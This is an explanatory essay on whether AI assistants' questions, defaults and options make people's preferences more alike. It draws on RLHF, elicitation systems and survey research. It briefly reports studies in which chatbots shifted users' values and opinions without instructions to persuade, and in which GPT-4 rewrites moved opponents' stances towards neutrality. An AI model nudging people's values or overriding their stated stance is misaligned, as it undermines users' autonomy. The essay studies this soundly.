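# Does AI-driven preference elicitation make people's preferences more alike?

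## How AI systems ask people what they want

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions, offering choices or watching what the person does. Pollsters, economists and market researchers developed many of the older methods. AI assistants now do it daily. Before planning a trip, recommending a laptop or writing a program, an assistant may ask about budget and taste, suggest an answer, or show a few options and record which one the person picks. These procedures can affect the preferences they measure. When different people get the same questions and suggestions, they may report similar preferences, or come to have them.

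Suppose two people each want to spend four days in Lisbon. One likes long walks, small bars and no fixed plan. The other likes museums and has a child who naps at 2 p.m. They use the same assistant, which asks for dates, a budget and some interests from a list. Both tick "food" and "culture". Each gets a plan with a morning in Belém, a tram ride, a food market and an evening of fado, and books it, reasonably content. Their plans are now more alike than their tastes were. The convergence could have arisen in what the two people want, in what they told the assistant, in what it inferred, or only in the itinerary.

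This case is invented, though researchers have observed parts of it. In *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents, and had the travellers try Google's Gemini and Tripadvisor's planner as they were in summer 2024. Tripadvisor's tool offered preset categories of interest. One traveller chose "nature", but none of the recommendations matched what he meant, and he suspected that the tool counted beaches as nature. Another asked for short trails and got biking trails. A human agent would ask a client who likes hiking whether that meant a paved path or a dirt trail in the mountains. Two of the travellers were returning to cities they knew, one to revisit old haunts and the other to avoid them, and a form that records only "has been before" would not distinguish them. The interviews show how detail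 gets lost, but not that different people's plans converge, because the researchers did not compare the travellers' plans.

Evidence is mixed on whether the tools recommend the same few options to everyone. In a test in *SynthTRIPs* (2025), a benchmark of travel queries, the now outdated Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended highly popular cities 79% of the time on average, and 77% when the query asked for less popular ones. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, put 96 queries to four assistants about cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali. Together, the assistants recommended 14.4% of the 4,776 venues there, but the most favoured venue received only 1.9% of all recommendations. Two visitors could therefore easily get different lists, both drawn from the same seventh of the venues. More varied queries would presumably turn up more venues. Norly, a company with a declared competing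 interest, funded and ran the audit.

### Ratings and comparisons

The simplest way to elicit a preference is to ask people to rate how much they like something from 1 to 5. They can answer quickly and rate each item on its own. But people don't share a common scale, so one person's 4 may mean the same as another's 3. A pairwise comparison avoids this problem by asking only which of two items a person prefers.

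To turn comparisons into scores, researchers commonly use a logistic model known as the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option $a$ a score $u_a$ and sets the probability that a person chooses $a$ over $b$ at

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u_a}}{e^{u_a}+e^{u_b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_a-u_b)}}$$

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose 100 travellers compare a museum day with a hike, and 70 choose the museum. The model fits this result when the museum's score is $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85, higher than the hike's. If the hike beats a beach day by the same margin, the museum's score is about 1.69 higher than the beach's, and the model predicts that 84% of travellers would choose the museum over the beach, although nobody has compared those two. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that divides the scores by a "temperature"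 of 0.5, which doubles every difference, so a gap of 0.85 predicts 84% instead of 70%.

Different groups of people can produce the same pooled score. The 70% could come from 100 people who would each pick the museum seven times in ten, or from 70 people who would always pick the museum and 30 who would always pick the hike. The fitted difference is 0.85 in both cases.

This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of training language models on people's judgements of their outputs. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, so that the differences between scores predict people's choices through the formula above. They use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for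 straying far from the model they started with. In the basic version, a single reward model is fitted to everybody's choices, so when judges split 70:30 between two answers, training favours the answer the 70% chose. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as aligning models to aggregated preferences, with no interactive step to discover what an individual wants.

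### Choosing the next question

A system that does question individuals needs an elicitation policy, a rule that decides which question, suggestion or set of options a person sees next. A printed form is a policy of the simplest sort, the same for everyone. An adaptive policy takes earlier answers into account, and a common rule for it is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain. Write $z$ for what the system does not yet know about the person, $h$ for the answers so far, and $v$ for the possible answers to a question $c$. The gain is

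$$I(v;z\mid h) = H[z\mid h] - \mathbb{E}_{v}\,H[z\mid h,(c,v)]$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In words: uncertainty now, minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the answer.

Suppose a system allows for two types of traveller, planners and wanderers, and considers them equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. It could ask whether the person wants a timed itinerary, to which 90% of planners and 10% of wanderers would say yes. Either answer moves the odds to nine to one and leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.53. If it instead asks whether the person likes good food, and 95% of both types would say yes, the gain is zero. Choosing questions by information gain therefore favours those that separate people, which should work against homogenization. But it separates them only by differences already in the model. If planners and wanderers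 differ among themselves in some way that the two types leave out, the system gains no information by asking about it.

Bose and colleagues built CAPE, a system that asks people how they want an assistant to word and structure its answers. It asks each user about five of 15 criteria, such as humour, formal definitions or real-world examples. Users reply on a scale of 1 to 5, and CAPE predicts their remaining preferences from patterns in other people's profiles. The researchers compared CAPE with a language model trained to ask questions by reinforcement learning, with a reward only at the end of each conversation. They tested both on simulated users with medical, mathematical, commonsense and social questions. When two users answered the same question differently, CAPE changed its next question 39–62% of the time, depending on the subject, compared with 0–28% for the trained model. On one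 medical task, the trained model asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything that any of them cared about.

In these experiments, training pushed an elicitation policy towards sameness, though the users were simulated. Another comparison from the experiments helps explain why this can happen. The researchers also tried asking no questions and giving everyone an answer that suited the average user for the task. On a scale where an answer with no preference information scores 0 and an answer written with full knowledge of the user scores 100, this approach scored 72–82. CAPE scored 77–87, and the trained questioner scored below the average-user answer in three of the four subjects. When an answer for the average user scores this well, a developer who looks only at the mean score has little reason to notice that the system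 treats everyone alike.

GUIDE, a system by Tiwari and colleagues, uses expected information gain to choose from a wider set of questions. It advises investors on portfolios, and at each turn it can ask them to choose between two portfolios, ask which of two considerations matters more, or check a possible rule, such as a limit on risk. It scores the possible questions on one scale, correcting for question types that yield less information than predicted, and a language model phrases the highest-scoring question. Investors can also type freely, and the language model converts what they write into evidence about their priorities. In tests with simulated investors, GUIDE gave better recommendations than earlier systems in the first few turns but was somewhat less stable later.

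### When a language model writes the questions

Both of these systems keep an explicit model of the person. Another approach leaves the matter to a language model, which reads the conversation so far and writes whatever question seems useful. The early reference point is generative active task elicitation, or GATE, which Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested with GPT-4. Older methods could adapt to a person's answers, as when a program picks the next example for the person to label, or could accept free text, as when the person writes a prompt. GATE does both. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of question:

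- invented examples for the person to judge, such as an article on fusion cuisine that the person might or might not want to read;
- yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health;
- open-ended questions, such as which hobbies the person enjoys and why.

They stated the aim as a quantity to minimize, averaged over people:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\,C(s)+\beta\,A(f,\hat f(s))\right]$$

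Here $s$ is everything the person supplied during the session, and $C(s)$ is the time and effort this took. The function $f$ is the person's own judgements, $\hat f(s)$ is the model's predictions of them, and $A$ is the gap between the two. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between effort and accuracy. The formula treats $f$ as fixed, but a questioner that nudged people towards more predictable judgements would also shrink the gap, and this would count as success under the formula.

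The experiment had 388 participants, with 20–30 for each combination of method and domain. The domains were article recommendations, the ethics of stealing a loaf of bread, and rules for what counts as a valid email address. Each participant spent five minutes with one method. The participant and the model then separately judged the same new cases, and the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the participant's answers. They also measured how quickly this probability rose during the session.

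GATE did better than prompts that participants wrote themselves in six of ten settings on absolute gain, and in seven of ten on the measure that accounted for speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than written prompts in every setting, though the sample was too small to establish significance for the moral cases. Participants found answering the questions no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less demanding. Prompt writers also did not always know what they wanted. For example, one wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

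Li and colleagues also checked whether the questioning had changed what people wanted. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after a GATE session with the share who said yes after only writing a prompt, and they saw no shift. This is also useful evidence about homogenization, because the share who say yes to a yes-or-no question determines how divided the group is. But with 20–30 prompt writers per domain, a share near one half has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate shift on any one case. Five minutes with GPT-4 is also much less exposure than months with an assistant that remembers its user.

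Later researchers trained models to elicit preferences instead of simply instructing them to do so. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) began with complete profiles of film viewers and removed one piece of information at a time, from the most specific to the most general. They then trained a model to ask the question that would restore each piece. The trained model asks about broad preferences such as genre first and specific ones such as favourite directors later. Every new user starts with an empty profile, so everyone starts with the same broad questions, and the model can treat users differently only on the basis of their answers.

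### From methods to products

A system can also infer preferences from behaviour instead of asking. Sun and colleagues note that recommender systems work from traces such as clicks and ratings, often with collaborative filtering. This method finds people whose records resemble yours and predicts that you will like what they liked. Inferring preferences this way requires no effort from users, but they can click only on what the system shows them.

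Products combine these methods. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a tool that asks about budget, features and who the item is for, and draws on memories of past conversations if the user allows it. While it searches, it shows products that the user can mark "More like this" or "Not interested". In Anthropic's tools for building applications on its model Claude, Claude writes both the clarifying questions and the multiple-choice answers shown to the user, often before it proposes a plan.

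In a session like this, the system can influence the answer at three points. The first is the question, which determines which of a person's preferences come up. The Lisbon form, for example, had no place to mention a child's nap. The second is the default, an answer or output that stands unless the person changes it. People can accept a default with little effort, and much the same is true of a suggested reply. The third is the set of alternatives on the screen, which limits what a choice can reveal, because someone who would have preferred a fifth hotel still has to pick from the four shown.

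## What it means for preferences to become more alike

Elicitation involves four quantities that differ from one person to the next, and an assistant's questions, defaults and alternatives could narrow the differences in any of them:

- the held preference: what a person wants apart from this elicitation, so far as there is such a thing;
- the stated preference: what the person reports or chooses during it;
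- the inferred preference: the system's estimate of what the person wants;
- the served output: what the system finally gives the person or does for them.

Researchers can record everything on this list except the held preference. When asked about their preferences, people may answer dishonestly or be influenced by the wording of the question. Choices are also hard to interpret, since a traveller who always books the first hotel listed may prefer those hotels or may never scroll down. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot infer both what someone prefers and how rational they are from behaviour alone, without adding normative assumptions.

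### How each can converge alone

Under social pressure, people can state similar preferences while still holding different ones. Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification* quotes his definitions of a private preference, which is what a person would express without social pressure, and a public preference, which is what the person conveys to others. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran uses the distinction to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised Eastern Europe. People had hidden their dislike of their governments, so the governments looked much more secure than they were. Solomon Asch found something similar in his conformity experiments, though he asked about matters of fact. According to Macmillan's *Concept Practice*, more than two-thirds of his participants went along with a group's wrong answer at least some of the time,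 but people who could answer privately almost always got it right.

Choices can also converge without any pressure. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes four companies that changed the default for their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, 25–43% had joined after six months. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86–96% were in the plan after the same period. If joining counts as 1 and staying out as 0, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share who join, so it fell from about 0.19–0.25 to 0.04–0.12. The employees' wish to save probably hadn't changed this much. Beshears and colleagues suggest procrastination as one explanation, and employees taking the default for a considered recommendation as another.

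The preferences a system infers become more alike whenever its model of people is coarser than their answers. If ten travellers describe ten different holidays to a system that classifies people only as planners or wanderers, it will store two profiles. The inferred preferences also depend on how people communicate. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI more accurately by making choices than by writing instructions, apparently because they found it hard to put their preferences into words. Written instructions might also make people look more alike if those who struggle to describe their preferences use the same phrases, but that experiment concerned accuracy, not how much the inferred preferences varied.

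The served output can converge even when the system has information about how people disagree. In *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025) collected comments on same-sex marriage and Islam from people in India and the United States, and had GPT-4, a model now long out of date, rewrite them constructively. The prompt stated which side the writer was on. In comments by opponents of same-sex marriage, appeals to tradition fell from 29.9% of the values expressed to 9.4%, close to the 8.9% in comments that supporters had written themselves. When the values in an opponent's comment changed, the stance also became neutral or supportive 91% of the time. Supporters' comments kept their stance. The study measured shares of values, not spread, but the two sides' comments evidently ended up closer together than their writers were. When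 other people compared the versions, American opponents of same-sex marriage found the human version closer to their own values 57% of the time, while American supporters chose the rewrite 68% of the time.

An assistant that acts for people can have the same effect. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that when language model agents chose for people, the choices became less distinctive and less diverse.

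The preferences people hold could also become more alike without anyone noticing. Two flatmates whose taste in films has grown similar may still get different recommendations, because each account draws on years of old ratings.

### Compared with what?

Homogenization means a smaller spread of preferences or outputs across people than a stated comparison condition would give. With variance as the measure of spread, one can write it as a ratio:

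$$R=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x_{\text{AI}})}{\operatorname{Var}(x_{\text{ref}})}$$

$x$ is one of the four quantities, measured the same way for comparable people in both conditions. A ratio below 1 means the AI condition homogenizes $x$ relative to the reference. Comparing the same people before and after a session isn't enough, because their answers may drift for other reasons.

The choice of reference determines what the ratio measures. If the comparison group has no elicitation until the final measurement, the ratio measures the effect of the whole session. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) has a control group of this kind, which did not talk to a language model. Opinions in that group hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two measurements. Conversations with a model shifted opinions even when the model had no instructions to persuade. Using a neutral questionnaire as the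 reference, with a fixed order and no suggested answers, separates the AI's effect from the effect of being asked questions. A human interviewer is the natural reference when an AI replaces one, as with the travel agents who asked what kind of hiking a client meant. But interviewers can influence people too, so matching them would not make an AI neutral. Comparing two AIs helps a developer choose between designs, but does not reveal any tendency the two share.

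The answer can therefore depend on the reference. Suppose travellers' stated preferences have a variance of 12 with no elicitation, 9 after a chat with an assistant and 6 after a tick-box form. The assistant makes preferences more alike relative to no elicitation, with a variance ratio of 0.75, but less alike relative to the form, with a ratio of 1.5.

Whether preferences have become more alike also depends on which differences count. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity is meaningful only in a context, so the people affected should say which differences they care about and how to measure them. For example, texts with a wide vocabulary can all make the same point. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that AI help made student essays more alike in some aspects of structure but not in others, and that a different prompt to the same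 model could make them more varied.

Some researchers use "homogenization" in another sense. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) is about "outcome homogenization", in which many systems give the same person the same result. If ten banks use one scoring program and all approve the same half of applicants, each applicant gets ten identical answers, but the applicants as a group are split evenly between approval and rejection, which is the most divided they could be. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) lists several such terms. The closest to this report's subject is "algorithmic monoculture", which it defines as the idea that algorithmic curation will make choices and preferences homogeneous.

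### Shift and spread

Suppose five users want 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 hours of planned activity on each day of a holiday. The mean is 5 hours. The squared distances from it are 25, 9, 0, 9 and 25, which average 13.6, so that is the variance. Different kinds of influence change these numbers in different ways:

| What happens | Hours wanted | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 2, 5, 8, 10 | 5 | 13.6 |
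| Everyone adds 1 | 1, 3, 6, 9, 11 | 6 | 13.6 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 5 | 2.5, 3.5, 5, 6.5, 7.5 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 8 | 4, 5, 6.5, 8, 9 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| The two lowest meet at 1, the two highest at 9 | 1, 1, 5, 9, 9 | 5 | 12.8 |
| The two lowest go to 0, the two highest to 10 | 0, 0, 5, 10, 10 | 5 | 20 |

Adding an hour to everyone's wishes is a common shift. The users have all moved in the same direction and are exactly as far apart as before. Moving them halfway to 5 homogenizes them without changing the mean, so a researcher who looked only at the average would see nothing. Moving them halfway to 8 does both. In general, if everyone moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to a target $t$, then

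$$x_i'=(1-\lambda)x_i+\lambda t,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(x')=(1-\lambda)^2\operatorname{Var}(x)$$

The point that preferences move towards affects their mean but not their variance, so a measure of spread shows how much preferences have converged, but not where. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* therefore separately considers whether essays written with AI help move towards what the AI would write alone, towards a midpoint between human and AI writing, or somewhere new.

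A limited scale can make an equal shift in everyone's preferences look like homogenization. If the form allows at most 10 hours, adding an hour to each answer gives 1, 3, 6, 9 and 10, and the variance falls to 11.76 only because the last user was already at 10.

Bias is error in the estimates of what users want. Suppose the users still want what they wanted at the start, and the other rows are the system's estimates. Adding an hour to every estimate biases the estimates by one hour on average but keeps the differences between users. Moving every estimate halfway to 5 halves those differences, so the user who wants no plans gets two and a half hours of them and the one who wants ten hours gets seven and a half. The average error is zero, so an audit that measured only average error would not detect the problem.

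In the last two rows of the table, people become more alike within groups. When the two lowest users agree on 1 hour and the two highest on 9, the overall variance hardly falls, because most of it came from the distance between the pairs. When the pairs instead agree on 0 and 10 hours, they also move apart, and the variance rises to 20. The population polarizes while each pair converges, and a single variance for everyone would not show the convergence.

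Two influences can move individuals by similar amounts but have different effects on the distance between groups. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared conversations with language models to deliberative polls, in which members of the public receive briefings and discuss an issue together. The conversations shifted people's beliefs in much the same way as the polls had, by an average of 0.94 or 1.30 points on a scale of 0 to 10, depending on the set of questions. The polls had also narrowed the gap between political parties, but the study found no evidence that the conversations did.

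People may also agree because they have learned the same thing. If all five users hear from the assistant that a heatwave is coming and cut their plans to about two hours a day, the spread falls. This counts as homogenization when they are compared with people who haven't heard the forecast, but it may not when they are compared with people who read it in a newspaper. To separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the assistant, researchers need a reference group that gets the same facts another way.

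### The Value Compass experiment

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came close to using such a reference. They randomly assigned 200 US adults to four groups of 50. In each of three tasks, participants read a real person's dilemma, wrote advice, and completed a questionnaire about their own values. The dilemmas involved a conflict between personal aims and ties to other people. In one, someone had to decide whether to take a better job in another city when their partner liked the city where they lived.

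Only the second task differed between the groups. Before writing their advice, three groups discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers prompted the models to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. The fourth group read a fixed text on the same screen. The researchers had synthesized this text from the three models' outputs, and it restated considerations already in the dilemma.

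In the questionnaire, people rated how much a series of short portraits resembled them, from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating, because someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3. They then calculated a score for personal focus:

$$\frac{4\,OC+3\,SE}{7}-\frac{5\,CO+5\,ST}{10}$$

$OC$ stands for openness to change, $SE$ for self-enhancement (such as achievement and power), $CO$ for conservation (such as tradition and security) and $ST$ for self-transcendence (concern for others). A score of zero means that personal and social values have equal weight.

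After the conversations, personal focus had risen in all three chatbot groups relative to the group that read the fixed text, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT ($d$ = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude ($d$ = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini ($d$ = 0.37), where $d$ is the difference divided by the standard deviation at the start. Most of the change came from higher self-enhancement, while raw ratings of concern for others changed little. By the third task, which involved no AI, the differences from the control group had almost disappeared. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people beforehand or again later, because a profile collected straight after a conversation may partly reflect what the conversation brought to mind.

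The participants had moved in the same direction. To test whether they had also become more alike, the researchers measured how far each person's four value scores were from the average of the others in the same group. Straight after the conversations, they found no reliable difference in this spread between the chatbot groups and the control group. By the third task, the spread had fallen by 8–22% in the chatbot groups and risen by 12% in the control group. The difference from the control group was statistically clear for ChatGPT and Gemini but not for Claude ($p$ = 0.06).

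Rahman and colleagues nevertheless report no detectable convergence in the direction of people's values. They separated a profile's direction, meaning the relative order and balance of someone's values, from its magnitude, meaning how strongly the person distinguishes between them. For example, two people may both put achievement first and tradition last, one by a wide margin and the other by a narrow one. Across the three chatbots combined, the overall spread of profiles shrank relative to the control group by 27% of its initial size, and the spread in magnitude by 39%. The spread in direction shrank by 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. However, the test was not very sensitive. On a related measure, it could reliably detect only changes of about 23 degrees or more in the spread of directions.

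By the definition above, this is a limited kind of homogenization relative to fixed AI text. People came to differ less in how sharply they ranked their values, but there was no sign that they ranked them more similarly. Oddly, the common shift came first, without a detectable fall in spread, and the spread had fallen only once the shift had faded.

Participants' advice was not detectably more alike than the control group's either, even though each chatbot gave much the same replies to everyone. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, replies from the same model to different people averaged 0.88–0.90, against 0.49–0.56 for the people's own messages. Participants did borrow from the chatbot, since their advice was closer to its replies to them than to its replies to someone else about the same dilemma.

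The control group had read AI text too, so comparing the groups would not reveal any homogenization that reading and conversation both cause. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than the reading, so the difference may have come from the exchange itself or from the extra time to think.

### Hard cases

A person's views and an AI's can converge without people becoming more alike. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people discussed an issue with a model whose starting position was some distance from their own. In the standard version, the average gap between person and model fell from 3.5 to 1.7 points, mostly because the model shifted its position while people hardly changed theirs. If a model moves towards each user's view, it gives different users more varied answers, so a shrinking gap between user and AI is not evidence that users are becoming more alike.

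The spread of stated preferences can also fall because they are measured more accurately. Some variation in answers comes from haste and misunderstanding. If the five users' real wishes have a variance of 13.6 and these errors add 4, their answers on a form will have a variance of 17.6. An assistant that clears up misunderstandings might reduce the variance from errors to 1, bringing the total to 14.6. The users' stated preferences would then be more alike, even though their real wishes differ as much as before.

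The definition is hardest to apply when people want the same thing for different reasons. Suppose two travellers choose a museum, one for the paintings and the other for the air conditioning. Their stated preferences are identical, but if the museum closes, one will want a gallery and the other a cinema. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of those things but an imperfect substitute for them. On that view, a system that records the choice but not the reason misses a difference between the travellers that will affect their later choices.

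People's reasons can also become more alike while their positions stay divided. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares essays by people and by language models on the same 195 debates from the *New York Times*. In the human essays, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% in the models' essays. The models' essays still disagreed on questions with two clear sides, with 56% in favour and 34% against, compared with 50% and 43% of the human essays. The models wrote alone, so their essays show which arguments an assistant might supply, not which ones people would adopt. If people did adopt these arguments, a survey that recorded only which side they were on could still show them almost as divided as before.

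## Whether people have the preferences they are asked about

An assistant can distort a preference only if the person already had one. A traveller asked whether she prefers small or large hotels may have decided years ago, or may never have thought about it. She will probably answer either way, and the two answers look the same in the record. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied such answers since the 1960s. Their findings make homogenization harder to measure, because some of the variety in people's answers may not reflect differences in what they want.

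### Answers without opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse analysed interviews in which American voters answered the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated from congressional voting records that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

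Converse found that voters' first answers predicted their third answers just as well as their second answers did. If voters had gradually changed their minds, the second answers should have been better predictors. He argued that this pattern could plausibly come only from a mixture of a hard core whose opinions never change and a remainder who answer at random. Researchers came to call the random answers non-attitudes.

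If a share $s$ of people have stable opinions and the rest toss a fair coin, the share who take the same side twice is

$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}$$

Setting this to 13/20 gives $s$ = 0.3, so roughly three people in ten would have a real opinion on a typical question. The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity, on which Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of people had real opinions. It fitted other questions less well, which he attributed to a small group who really had changed their minds.

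Non-attitudes make people look more divided than they are. Suppose 30 of 100 travellers want a hotel in the centre, and the other 70 don't care and answer at random. On average, 65 will say "centre", and the variance of the answers will be 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.25, even though nobody wants to stay outside the centre. If an assistant phrases the question so that all 70 say "centre" too, the variance of stated preferences falls to zero without any change in the preferences people hold.

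People who have no opinion on one subject may have a firm one on another. Converse found that voters who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much more stable answers about it, and he described the electorate as made up of "issue publics". Similarly, a parent may know exactly when a child has to nap but have no view about trams.

### Answers from whatever comes to mind

People who have views on an issue can still give unstable answers about it. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, describe a teacher who insisted in May that the government should spend more because education was in crisis. A month later, the teacher wanted spending cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher seems to have held both views, with a different one coming to mind each time.

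Zaller and Feldman explain this with three assumptions. Most people have reasons for favouring each side of most issues. They answer a question by averaging the reasons that come to mind at that moment. Which reasons come to mind is partly chance, but people are more likely to think of ones that have come up recently. When interviewers asked people to stop and think about an issue before answering, roughly 75% showed some sign of ambivalence.

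People's remarks also correlated with their answers, at about 0.4 on average when they made the remarks before answering and 0.7 when they made them afterwards. The higher figure could partly reflect people justifying an answer they had just given, though Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the gap to errors in recording the answers.

A well-known Cold War experiment shows how an earlier question can bring a consideration to mind. When interviewers asked Americans whether to let communist reporters into the United States, 37% said yes. When they began by asking whether the Soviet Union should let American reporters in, which most people favoured, 73% supported letting communist reporters in. Presumably the question about American reporters made people think about fairness.

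Changing the order of the questions nearly doubled support but hardly changed how divided people were. The variance fell only from 0.23 to 0.20, because the change mainly moved the majority from no to yes. If half the sample had answered in each order, 55% would have said yes, and the variance would have been about 0.25, higher than for either order alone. An assistant that always asks its questions in the same order would therefore get less varied answers than a survey that mixes the orders, even from the same people.

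Under the averaging assumption, a suggestion could also reduce the spread. Suppose each person averages three considerations of their own, and the assistant adds a fourth that affects everyone equally. People's own considerations now make up three quarters of the answer, so the variance falls to $(3/4)^2$, or 56%, of what it was. However, a suggestion can also increase the spread by pushing people in opposite directions. For example, mentioning nightlife might attract one traveller and put off another.

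The theory doesn't imply that people will adopt every view presented to them. Zaller later wrote that his 1992 model of public opinion overlooks some attitudes that are harder for political elites to shape.

### When the method changes the answer

People can also contradict themselves consistently. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews experiments in which people preferred one gamble when they made a choice and the other when they set a price. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of these in a Las Vegas casino, with pairs of bets such as this one:

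- the "P bet", with an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24;
- the "$ bet", with a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Participants first chose one, and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but priced the $ bet higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the P bet, 87% still priced the $ bet higher.

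The same people split about 50:50 when they chose between the bets, for a variance of 0.25, but favoured the $ bet by 88:12 when they priced them, for a variance of 0.11. An assistant that asked for prices would therefore find less than half as much disagreement as one that asked for choices, and there is no obvious reason to call either result the true one.

Slovic explains the prices partly by anchoring. People start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the odds, but not far enough. When they choose, they focus more on the odds. In a later experiment, reversals were less common when the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a dinner (24%) than when they were money (41%), as one would expect if people focus more on a money prize when naming a sum of money.

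Anchoring makes answers more alike when everyone starts from the same number, such as a typical hotel price that an assistant mentions. If people instead start from the price of the last hotel they stayed in, their anchors differ and their answers needn't converge.

Carelessness doesn't fully explain preference reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who chose the same bet three times but bid more for the other one each time. He bid 400 points every time for the bet he had chosen, and 500, 650 and 550 for the other. Each method gave the same ranking every time, so repeating either one alone would have made his answers look reliable. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by using better incentives and controls, but they still found reversals. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback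 and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can evidently learn to be consistent, but most don't get that sort of practice with decisions like planning a honeymoon.

### Question formats and apparent disagreement

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. If a share $a$ of people always say yes, and a share $p$ of the others do, the total share who say yes is $a+(1-a)p$. Suppose a fifth of travellers always say yes. If 80% of the others want to visit a famous sight, 84% of all travellers will say yes, and the variance of the answers falls from 0.16 to 0.13. If only 20% of the others want to visit an obscure museum, 36% will say yes, and the variance rises from 0.16 to 0.23. Acquiescence therefore makes answers vary less when a suggestion is popular and more when it is unpopular, so an assistant that mostly suggests popular things would make its users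 look more alike than they are.

The order of the options can also change people's answers to a closed question, which has a fixed list of options. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) call these changes response-order effects. A fixed order pulls everyone towards the same position on the list. Shuffling the options for each person removes this shared pull, but the order still influences each person's answer. Zaller and Feldman make a similar complaint about randomizing the order of questions, which they regard as a way of making the problem less conspicuous.

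They also cite evidence that people answer open questions quite differently from closed ones. A closed list can make people look more alike, as with the two Lisbon travellers who both ticked "food". It can also make them look more different, when people with no opinion pick different options.

Leaving out a "don't know" option also scatters people's answers. In the hotel example, 70 of the 100 travellers would choose that option if they could, and the other 30 would agree completely. But offering it solves only part of the problem. Zaller and Feldman report results from two survey questions that explicitly let people say they hadn't thought about the issue. Only about half gave the same answer six months later, compared with the roughly 30% expected by chance.

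### The ratings used to train language models

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these ideas to RLHF. They argue that developers have worked hard on how to combine people's judgements and have rarely asked whether the judgements are preferences at all. They distinguish four types of response, each of which calls for different treatment:

| Type | What it is | What to do with it |
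|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers to complete the task | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The answer comes from a fault in the task or a misreading | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The answer reflects the rater's values or tastes | Train on it, allowing for disagreement |

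To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, and asking several questions about the same underlying value. These checks can't detect raters who understand the question differently from one another. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean supportive, both will pass.

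They tried the approach on two existing datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

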